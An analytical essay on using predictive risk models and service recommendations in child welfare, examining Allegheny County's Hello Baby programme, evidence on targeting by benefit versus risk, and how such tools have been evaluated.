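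Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful and takes months to bring any benefit, so it is futile for someone who will soon die. They studied 98,090 patients who had such an operation in 2010 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. About 4% died between one and twelve months afterwards, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. They calculate that giving this group's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

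Even this example needs some information about benefit. If the patients closest to death also had the most painful joints, operating on them might still be worthwhile. As a rough check, Kleinberg and colleagues looked at physical therapy, injections and doctor visits for joint pain, and found that these did not vary significantly with predicted mortality.

They also list "predicting highest risk youth for targeting interventions" as a prediction problem, but I think this conflicts with their own formula. A programme for teenagers at risk is meant to change what happens to them, so it is a rain dance, as is home visiting. Child welfare has some umbrella problems, such as estimating how many foster homes a county will need next year, since recruiting foster carers has little effect on how many children are in danger.

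Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reply in *Against Predictive Optimization* that umbrella problems are very rare. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages about systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them, and examined eight systems closely, including Allegheny's screening tool. They say they found no case in which a decision-maker could identify the best intervention without a causal model. Acting on a prediction can also help bring about the predicted outcome. They cite evidence that a judge who sets higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely.

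In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues draw the sweeping conclusion that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" unless the developers can justify them. They reworded the abstract for the 2024 journal version, which instead says that the systems' problems cause them to fail on their own terms.

The Colorado trial is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because it suggests that a prediction can improve a decision without identifying the best action. Teams there saw an ordinary risk score, with no causal model behind it, and the children seem to have suffered less harm. Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers themselves considered how much an investigation would help each family. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimate the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They find that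 each one more than pays for itself, but they don't conclude that governments should necessarily expand them.

Wang and colleagues' objection is much harder to answer on the narrower question of which service to choose. But an agency that switched from risk scores to estimates of benefit would address only one of the seven flaws they list. An estimate of how much child care reduces removals still uses removals as a stand-in for harm, and it may still be wrong when another county adopts it.

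### Two families with the same score

Most agencies have several services, so they must decide what to offer as well as whom to help. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem using the example of a college that wants its first-year students to return. Some students need tutoring because they haven't grasped the mathematics, and others need financial aid because they work too many hours. Midterm grades predict who will leave, but they don't show whether a student needs tutoring or financial aid.

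In the simplest version of their model, a student returns only if they have both the mathematics and the money they need, and the college can fix one of these problems. Suppose each problem independently affects a quarter of students. Then of every 16 students, 9 have neither problem, 3 lack only the mathematics, 3 lack only the money and 1 lacks both. If the college can offer only tutoring, the results depend on what it knows.

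| What the college knows | Students it tutors | Students who return because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly who would leave | 7 | 3 |
| Who fails a mathematics test | 4 | 3 |
| Who lacks only the mathematics | 3 | 3 |

Allocating tutoring by a perfect prediction of who will leave wastes four of the seven places. A mathematics test predicts leaving less well, because it misses the three students who lack only money, but allocating by the test wastes only one place. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, when outcomes and needs are each either good or bad, the outcome is the most useful single thing to estimate only if one action would work for everybody, whatever their difficulties.

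They call a measurement "pivotal" if it shows that one specific action would be enough. Their example is whether a student holds a Pell grant, a federal grant for American students in exceptional financial need. A student who holds one is also in good academic standing, so what the student lacks is probably money.

The right service for the two siblings might depend on why no adult was home on Saturday night. Subsidised child care could solve the problem if their mother works a night shift and is otherwise coping, but it would leave the main danger in place if she was out drinking. The family's records and its score of 17 could be the same in either case, so someone would have to ask her which was true.

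The proof generously assumes that the college already knows how each need affects the outcome and that tutoring always works for a student who needs it. It also treats every measurement as using the same share of a limited budget. But a county's software can calculate a risk score in seconds from records it already holds, while a proper assessment of a parent's drinking may take a worker all afternoon. An agency could therefore reasonably use the score to decide which families to assess first, then use the assessments to decide what to offer them.

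### What the agency would need to know

To estimate the benefit of a service, an agency needs records of which families received it and what happened afterwards to families who did and did not receive it. It also needs to know how it chose the recipients. A record that a worker offered child care isn't enough, because the family may have refused it or waited six months for a place.

A lottery makes the comparison straightforward. If a service has more applicants than places and the agency draws names, then among families with the same characteristics

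estimated τ(x) = share placed among those who lost − share placed among those who won

Agencies usually give places in a service to the families who seem to need it most, which can make a helpful service look harmful. Suppose a service lowers the risk of placement from 40% to 30% for high-need families and from 10% to 5% for low-need ones. The agency has 500 places for 1,000 families and gives 400 of those places to the high-need group.

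| Group | Placed, with the service | Placed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Low need | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All families | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

The service helped both groups, but 25% of the families who received it had a child placed in care, compared with 16% of those who did not. A model trained only on the bottom row would recommend against the service. Comparing high-need families with each other corrects this mistake if someone recorded which families were high-need. If caseworkers chose families because of something they noticed in the home but never wrote down, no statistical adjustment can account for it.

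The same problem affects attempts to check risk scores. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* that an agency is likely to step in once it considers a family high-risk. The family's outcome then reflects both the original danger and the agency's response.

Even with a lottery, the agency would need many families. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a trial of the first home-visiting service would need about 240 type B families with the service and 240 without it. For type A, whose risk falls by only 2 points, it would need about 9,300 in each group. Showing that type B gains more than type A would take nearly 6,000 families in all. These figures are for one service and two types of family. A tool that recommends the best of six services would need far more families.

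If a lottery is impossible, the agency can look for a cut-off or an administrative accident, as some of the studies of scores and defaults did. But a cut-off provides evidence mainly about the families near it, and a recommendation tool has to cover every family.

### Should help go to the worst-off or to those who gain most?

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a large trial in rural Kenya to compare the two approaches. The charity GiveDirectly gave cash grants of about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, in villages the researchers chose at random. The researchers used 16 facts about each of 4,749 poor households, such as its size and major possessions, to predict both how little it would have without the grant and how much it would gain from it.

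They then identified the most deprived half of the households and, separately, the half that would gain most from the grant. The most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the high-gain half, but the grant raised consumption by 64% more in the high-gain half. Household size was the strongest predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households were better off per person without the grant and gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a new venture.

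The trial also shows that a method that predicts risk well can badly overestimate benefits. The researchers preferred a "generalized random forest", which is designed to find differences in treatment effects. They compared it with the lasso, which Douglas County's developers used to predict removals, and with ordinary regression. The groups that the lasso and regression selected were predicted to gain 53% and 151% more than the forest's group, but they gained about 20% less.

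Haushofer and colleagues give more weight to gains by poorer households and vary how much more. Even at the strongest preference for redistribution they considered, 64% of the recipients in the best choice by consumption came from outside the most deprived half. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that choosing by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the policymaker's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

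One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, though the random assignment and a plan registered in advance limit how much this could have affected the results. A bigger difficulty for a child-welfare agency is that a household can spend cash on whatever it lacks, whereas a parenting class can't be put to other uses. The choice of outcome also matters. On an index of how often people went without food, the most deprived half gained as much as the high-gain half. The researchers think the index understates gains in large households, but a charity mainly concerned with hunger might reasonably have chosen the most deprived half.

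The ethical reply is that the worst-off have a claim to help even if they gain less from it. In the home-visiting example, each home-visiting slot prevents four times as many placements in type B as in type A. An agency should still choose type A if it thinks that preventing a placement there is worth more than four times as much as preventing one in type B. That judgment could be reasonable if the type A children are living through far worse things in the meantime. The visits may also do good that a count of placements doesn't measure, such as helping a child who stays at high risk of removal to eat properly and get to school.

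I think this reply is a good reason to help type A families, but a weaker reason to give them this particular service. After home visiting, 38 of every 100 type A families still have a child placed in care. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that aiming one programme at those who gain most could strengthen the case for aiming others at the most deprived. The agency could send the home visitor to type B families and spend money on finding out what would work for type A, perhaps residential treatment where parents can keep their children with them.

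Moon and colleagues describe how an emphasis on people "most in need" can also divert public help from those who need only temporary support to recover. A tool labels these people low-risk and screens them out, even though a little help might have been enough.

### Three products sold under one name

Agencies and vendors use "service recommendation" for at least three kinds of output. The table applies each to the siblings, again with invented figures.

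| Product | What the software works out | What the agency has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tier with a rule | The score is 17, and families who score 15 to 20 get home visiting | Families in that tier gain most from that service |
| Match to recorded needs | No adult was home on Saturday night, so offer child care | The record is right, and child care meets the need |
| Estimate of benefit | The risk is 20%, and child care would lower it to 13% but home visiting only to 19% | The past comparisons were fair and still apply |

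A risk tier with a rule is the easiest kind of service recommendation to build, because the agency only has to attach a service to a band of scores. Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme for families with newborns works this way. The rule may be sensible if staff know from other evidence that the service works for high-risk families. But the software has estimated only the families' risk, so hiding the score from the caseworker doesn't remove any of the score's weaknesses.

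Matching a service to recorded needs is closer to ordinary social work. In *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023) note that child-welfare services traditionally looked at a family's dangers and strengths to give it individual help. They argue that no single estimate of risk gives a complete picture, partly because a family's circumstances keep changing. More than 1,000 American agencies have used the NCFAS, an assessment in which a caseworker rates areas such as parental capabilities and family safety from −3 to +2. A negative rating marks a problem, and software could match that problem to a service.

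Assessments like this have their own weaknesses. Moon and colleagues tested whether the NCFAS and a questionnaire about parents' attitudes predicted which children at an agency in the American Midwest would return to their parents. Some families had no scores because they had refused the assessment or staff could not reach them. The most accurate model, which used the questionnaire, was right in 86.4% of cases but identified only 16.7% of those in which the child did not go home. Liu and colleagues' argument implies that an assessment can predict outcomes badly and still be useful for choosing a service, as the mathematics test was. But an accurate record that a parent drinks doesn't show that the local treatment programme works.

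Only an estimate of benefit compares what would happen to a family with each service and without any. The software estimates the effect of every available service and recommends the one with the largest benefit, after allowing for cost and the number of free places. A Swiss experiment gave caseworkers in employment offices estimates of roughly this kind. Service recommendations are the hardest product to build, and their errors may be the hardest for a caseworker to notice, because she never sees what another service would have done for the same family.

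A tool could display "Offer subsidised child care" based on a family's risk tier, a match to its recorded needs, or an estimate of how much child care would help. Before buying the tool, an agency could ask the developers which families without child care they used for comparison, and why those families did not receive it. If the developers made no such comparison, the recommendation is based on a risk tier or a match to recorded needs, and the agency will need other evidence that child care helps.

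## What has happened where workers receive service recommendations?

Outreach workers in Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme phone the parents of newborns selected by a predictive model, but never see the model's score. The county launched the programme in September 2020, four years after its hotline screening tool. It uses the baby's score to decide how much help to offer, and parents may refuse the help.

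Allegheny County wanted to find families before anyone reported them to child welfare. In half of the cases where abuse or neglect killed or seriously injured a child, nobody had made a report, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). Existing services were missing many of these families too. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) found that only about 15% of children born in the county received any preventive service that its records covered. Most of the families in home-visiting programmes did not have high or complex needs.

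### From the birth to the phone call

Suppose the mother of the two invented siblings has a third baby. Hospital staff give her a leaflet about Hello Baby, and the county later posts her a card. She then has two weeks to tell the county not to score her family. If she does nothing, the county runs the model four to six weeks after the birth and gives the baby a score from 1 to 20. This model is separate from the hotline tool, which gave the older children a 17.

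The model weighs 59 facts from birth records and from the county's child-welfare, homelessness and justice records. The developers left out medical records because the county has them only for people whose care the government pays for. In *Hello Baby Ethical Review*, one of the ethical reviews the county commissioned, Daro (2019) listed the facts in an early version of the model, including whether the mother smoked during pregnancy, whether she planned to breastfeed, and how many months each parent had spent in jail. Daro noted that very few of the facts described the family's current situation.

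The score places the family in one of three tiers. Lysy's *Hello Baby*, which restates a federal profile of the programme, gives the current score bands.

| Tier | Score | Who provides the help | What they offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Any | Hospitals, a helpline, volunteers who text | Information and advice |
| Family Support | 17 or 18 | A neighbourhood family centre | Home visits, parenting classes, help with housing and jobs, food and nappies |
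| Priority | 19 or 20 | Healthy Start, a community organisation, or a University of Pittsburgh team | A small team that can work with the family until the child turns three, with help to get child care, housing and treatment |

The model therefore sets the level of help but doesn't recommend specific services. If the new baby scores 19, the Priority team asks the mother what she needs, and they draw up a plan together. Healthy Start reviews the plan every 90 days. Families can also enter the two upper tiers without the model, by asking for help or through a referral from a hospital or doctor.

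The mother is scored unless she opts out, but she has to agree before anyone provides a service. She can leave at any time and come back later.

### One in five

The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home before age three. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, built it from the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015 and tested it on about a quarter of them. About 1.8% of all the children were removed by age three. In the test group, 19.9% of the children with the highest 5% of scores were removed, accounting for 54.1% of all removals.

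In 10,000 births, 500 babies would get the top score. About 100 of them would go into care and 400 would not. About 80 other babies would go into care without getting the top score.

The county somewhat overstated these results to parents. It called the model 92% accurate and said it performed better than digital mammography in women without symptoms. The 92% is an AUC, not the share of predictions that were right. A model that predicted no baby would be removed would be right about 98% of the time. The county also wrote that around 1 in 4 of the highest-risk newborns would have been removed, but its own figure was 20%, or 1 in 5.

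The four in five families for whom the prediction is wrong are only offered help. Vaithianathan and colleagues think this kind of mistake is unlikely to harm a family, though it uses up places that others may need more. Whether it does harm depends partly on how the offer sounds. Allegheny County DHS's *Answers for Parents about the Predictive Risk Model* (2020) is a script for the staff who phone parents. If a mother asks how she got on the list, the worker explains that a model estimates how likely her family is to become involved with child welfare. Some parents will still be glad of the help, but others will feel accused.

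The published accuracy also describes a smaller Priority tier than the present one. At first only babies who scored 20 qualified. The county then found that families who scored 19 had similar characteristics and added them, which doubled the tier to the top 10% of scores. In the developers' data, about 181 of every 10,000 children were removed. The removal rate in the larger tier would be between 10%, if none of the babies who scored 19 were removed, and 18% (181 in 1,000), if every removed child had scored 19 or 20.

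The developers also checked the model against deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment. Children in the top 5% were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to suffer one. But fewer than 2 children in 1,000 suffered one, so more than 99% of the top group did not. According to Allegheny County DHS, the high-risk group included 23% of the infants who died from accidents, violence or maltreatment, so the model would not have directed the most intensive help to the families of the other 77%.

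Simpler rules did worse. When the developers selected teenage mothers, or a random group of families on Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), the children in those families were about three times as likely as others to die or nearly die. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimate that choosing families with the model could make an intensive service seven times as cost-effective as choosing them by poverty. They add that this assumes the service works for families at extremely high risk, and cite a 2016 review that found almost no rigorous research on families with several such problems at once.

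### A hidden score and an open file

Outreach workers receive a name, an address and a phone number. The script has them tell parents that they do not see the confidential information behind the list. But the county gave its Priority provider, Healthy Start, access to some of the same information. Under Allegheny County DHS's *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (2020), Healthy Start could look up a referred family's history with child welfare and other public services in ClientView, a county application.

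Some residents had asked that Healthy Start hear the family's own story before looking at any records, but the county and its partners decided that the background would help workers engage the family. So a worker might not know that a baby scored 19 but could read about the mother's earlier child-welfare case before phoning her. If the purpose of hiding the score is to stop workers from prejudging a family, the file could easily do more damage than the score. A mother who had heard the script and later learned about ClientView would have good reason to feel misled.

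Workers can also guess the score from the service. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, which reviewed Hello Baby under its provisional name, pointed out that anyone who knows which service a family receives also knows the lowest score that qualifies for it. Allegheny County DHS's *What is Hello Baby?* lists the draft among the programme's ethical reviews and notes that the county has since changed the design. One change partly answers Veale's objection. In the plan Veale saw, families could enter the intensive services only through the model, but a Priority family may now have come through a hospital and have a low score.

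The county told parents that it would not keep the information the algorithm generated, electronically or on paper. But Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) said the county would permanently maintain the databases for everyone it scored, for research and validation, and that only analysts could see the scores. Keeping the scores is reasonable, since nobody can check a model's predictions once they are deleted, but the county should have told parents it would do so. Deletion would also protect families less than it seems to because, as Veale explained, anyone who has the model and the original records can calculate the scores again.

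Allegheny County pledged that child-welfare staff would never see the Hello Baby score and that nobody would use it to decide whether to investigate a family. Refusing the programme or dropping out does not affect an open child-welfare case, and staff will not report a family just for saying no. The county's *Hello Baby* page describes the programme as "unaffiliated with child protective services".

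In practice, Hello Baby and child welfare overlap a good deal. The county expected that about 40% of families eligible for the most intensive tier would already be involved with child welfare when the baby was born. Hello Baby workers must also report suspected abuse. If anyone reports a family, the child-welfare caseworker can see in ClientView that the family is involved with Hello Baby and can contact the Hello Baby team. The county acknowledged that a caseworker might infer the family's risk from that involvement.

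How many extra reports this contact causes is disputed. Vaithianathan and colleagues cite research suggesting that any such effect is small compared with the benefits of prevention. Veale recommended that the county monitor whether the programme leads it to collect more data on the families it targets. The county called the concern valid and said it was considering keeping records of preventive services out of its data. Without such a safeguard, accepting help could raise a family's risk score in a later model.

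### The trial that the county planned

The plan Veale reviewed included a randomised trial. Each year the county would offer the new services to 240 babies whose scores qualified them and leave another 110 with the ordinary ones. Veale thought a rigorous evaluation had ethical value of its own but asked whether the county could do it more proportionately. For example, it could compare these families with similar ones at hospitals outside the scheme, or let families in the comparison group ask for a separate assessment.

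The trial would have been small. If it included only babies born in one year, and 20% of the comparison group went into care by age three, the services would have had to cut that rate to about 9% for the trial to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few social programmes work that well, especially when many families turn down the offer. Including babies born over several years would have allowed the trial to detect a smaller effect.

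By the launch, the county was promising only that its evaluation would balance rigour with its responsibility to serve as many families as it could afford. Two research organisations, the Urban Institute and Chapin Hall, evaluated the programme by comparing children born before it began with children born after. This design let the county offer help to families who would have lost the lottery, but it made the effect of that help much harder to measure.

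### Who said yes

Daro had doubted that the families at highest risk would take part. Earlier research on home visiting found that parents with addictions, no stable home or violent partners struggled to engage fully with voluntary programmes. *Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) reports what percentage of families outreach staff had reached by 2023, what percentage of those enrolled, and what percentage of enrolled families went on to use further services. Multiplying the percentages together gives these approximate figures.

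| Of every 100 families in the tier | Priority | Family Support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reached the family | 79 | 66 |
| The family enrolled | 32 | 15 |
| The family went on to use further services | 12 | 4 |

The county met its goal of enrolling 30% of Priority families. Enrolment was also higher in the Priority tier than in the one below, which is encouraging given Daro's doubts. But the two tiers offered different things, so the comparison doesn't show that higher-risk parents are more willing to accept the same service. The figures also don't show whether the parents who accepted were the ones whose children were in most danger. About 88 of every 100 families the county had marked for its most intensive help did not end up using further services.

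Lysy reports that the county's contact details were often out of date, so some of those families never had a chance to refuse. In August 2022 the county assigned first contact to dedicated outreach teams, and it offered parents a $25 gift card for signing up at the hospital. One Priority provider described staff still pursuing evidently uninterested families three months after the referral because the funder wanted proof of every possible effort. This is hard to reconcile with a voluntary service, because a mother who has already had one child-welfare investigation may not feel free to ignore a fourth call about her baby from an organisation that works for the county.

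Timing was another obstacle. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024), slides on the evaluation's early findings, shows what happened first to 12,062 babies born in 2021. Among the 495 babies in the highest-risk tier, an investigation or foster placement came first for 193 (39%) and Hello Baby for 115 (23%). In the next tier down, Hello Baby came first for 36% and an investigation for 12%.

One reason is that the Priority service was still a pilot, in an area with about a quarter of the county's population. Another is that the model ran too late for many of these babies. When the first event was an investigation, it came a median of 13.5 (apparently days) after the birth, but the county did not score babies until they were at least four weeks old. In October 2023 the county added a second algorithm that can score a family as soon as a hospital refers it.

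### Fewer investigations, but no fewer placements

The evaluators measured outcomes in the first year of life. According to the Society for Social Work and Research's *Infants, Risk, and Well-Being* (2026), they counted first investigations, first investigations that confirmed maltreatment, and first foster-care placements. They used a discrete-time hazard model, which divides the year into short intervals. For each interval t it estimates the chance

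h(t) = P(first investigation in interval t | no investigation before t)

If the year has twelve intervals, a baby's chance of an investigation within the year is

1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(12))

The evaluators then asked whether these chances fell for babies born after the launch. The comparison includes every baby, even those whose parents refused help or never answered the phone, so differences between parents who accept help and those who don't cannot distort the result.

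*Hello Baby* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) reports statistically significant falls in investigations and confirmed investigations (p < 0.0021 for both) and no significant change in placements. The conference summary does not give the size of the falls.

The pandemic could also have caused these falls. Hello Baby began six months into it, when home visits had stopped and hospital staff were overwhelmed, and either could have affected how many babies came to the attention of someone who might report them. The evaluators compared the county only with its own past, although they could have compared the pilot area with the rest of the county until the Priority service went countywide in February 2022. Huhr and colleagues call the result corroborating evidence and say that a stronger causal claim would require the falls to last.

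The result for placements may look like a failure, since removal is what the model predicts. But the programme would have to be extraordinarily effective to change the county's total. Suppose that Priority services halved the risk of removal for every family that enrolled, and that 32% of families in the top 5% did so. That group accounts for 54% of removals, so the total would fall by

0.54 × 0.32 × 0.5 ≈ 9%

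With about 13,000 births a year, this would reduce the number of children removed by age three from roughly 240 to 220. Chance alone makes a number of that size vary by about 15 from one year's births to the next. The evaluation could easily have missed a real benefit, especially because it followed the babies for only one year.

The same low enrolment makes it harder to credit the two upper tiers with a large fall in investigations. Another part of the programme may have contributed, because a nurse who is worried about a mother with no food in the house can now refer her to Hello Baby instead of calling the hotline. The evaluators say the county's theory is to give families other ways to get help. Families benefit when they are spared an unnecessary investigation, but a hospital could make that referral without a predictive model.

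Hello Baby also brought new staff, emergency money for rent, meal deliveries and hospital outreach. The evaluation measures the whole package together, so even a large and certain benefit would not show that withholding the score from workers helped.

### Advice that a caseworker can ignore

Hello Baby's outreach workers cannot easily disregard the model, because it produces the list of people they call. Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit also gives its staff a list of people to contact and help. A caseworker who is already with a client, however, can read a recommendation and still do what she had planned.

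In Swiss employment offices, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner tested a system that predicted how each jobseeker would fare in each available programme. They randomly chose half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices to receive the predictions. Those caseworkers could still choose any programme, and they mostly ignored the system.

The Swiss system came closer to estimating benefit than Hello Baby does, because it compared programmes for the same person. But an experiment cannot show whether the advice was good if caseworkers ignore it. If the predictions change one placement in twenty, and each change adds two months of work, average time in work rises by only three days.

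The Swiss caseworkers may have had sound reasons for ignoring the system, such as knowing that a client could not travel to a course, or they may have preferred their own judgement. Either way, the result counts against the idea that workers who distrust a risk score will readily follow a recommendation. Colorado's screening teams also mostly kept to their own decisions, but in one county there, children seem to have benefited from the score anyway. Seeing a score can lead a team to think differently about a family even when no action is recommended, but a recommended programme can help the client only if somebody arranges it.

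### When the help is not there

A recommendation is also useless if the service has no places. According to Hello Baby's script for parents, the county would like to offer the programme's services to every new parent but cannot afford to. Daro warned that giving priority to families with the highest scores could take places from families with less serious difficulties, whom the existing programmes had a record of helping. The federal grant that helped start Hello Baby ended in September 2024. The county has since obtained state money, but Lysy notes that a cut in child-welfare funding could affect plans to expand.

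All Virginia News' *In-home services cases opened for 31% of high-risk CPS referrals in 2025* (2026) describes two draft scorecards from Virginia's Department of Social Services. The state rated 25% of valid child-protection referrals as high or very high risk in both 2024 and 2025. It opened in-home services cases for 23% of those high-risk referrals in 2024 and 31% in 2025. The scorecards don't show that the ratings came from a machine-learning model, but an agency would face the same gap between risk ratings and services whatever produced the ratings.

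Virginia's department acknowledged, in the same words on both cards, that only a small portion of high-risk cases received in-home services. Some of the other 17 families may have refused services, and others may have received help from a community organisation, which the cards do not count. The figures therefore don't show that all 17 needed a service that the state didn't have.

Workers may also have thought that a family needed nothing. In a separate state report for the year to June 2025, workers handling family assessments (a response other than a formal investigation) marked services as not needed for 47% of the very-high-risk entries and 53% of the high-risk ones. They may have overlooked families in trouble, or the ratings may have reflected an old history that no current service would address. An agency that automatically recommended a service to every high-risk family would contradict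 its own workers about half the time.

To find out why a family did not receive help, an agency has to record whether a worker offered the service, whether the family accepted it, whether a place was available and whether the family used it. Hello Baby's evaluators tracked contact, enrolment and use, so the county learned that it was losing many families before anyone had spoken to them. An agency can't tell from a single percentage like Virginia's whether services were lacking or parents were unwilling to use them, and more money would fix only a lack of services.

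### Comparing a score with a score-free recommendation

Hello Baby's evaluators compared the years before and after an entire programme, the Swiss experiment compared predictions with no predictions, and the two American trials of visible scores compared a score with no score. None of these studies compared workers who saw a risk score with workers who saw only a recommended service. Comparing results across them cannot separate the effect of the output's form from the effects of the place, the service and the worker's job.

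Allegheny County could run the missing comparison without denying anyone help. It would make the same offer to every family that scored 19 or 20, and randomly choose whether the outreach worker also saw the score. About 1,300 babies a year get these scores. If 32% of families enrol when the score is hidden, one year's babies would be enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. The county could also count how often workers in each group reported a family to the hotline, which is the harm that hiding the score is supposed to prevent. That would take longer to measure, because such reports are probably much rarer than enrolments. Workers who saw some scores might also start to guess the rest, so it would be better to show scores to all the workers on an outreach team or to none of them, though the county would then need more families for the same precision.
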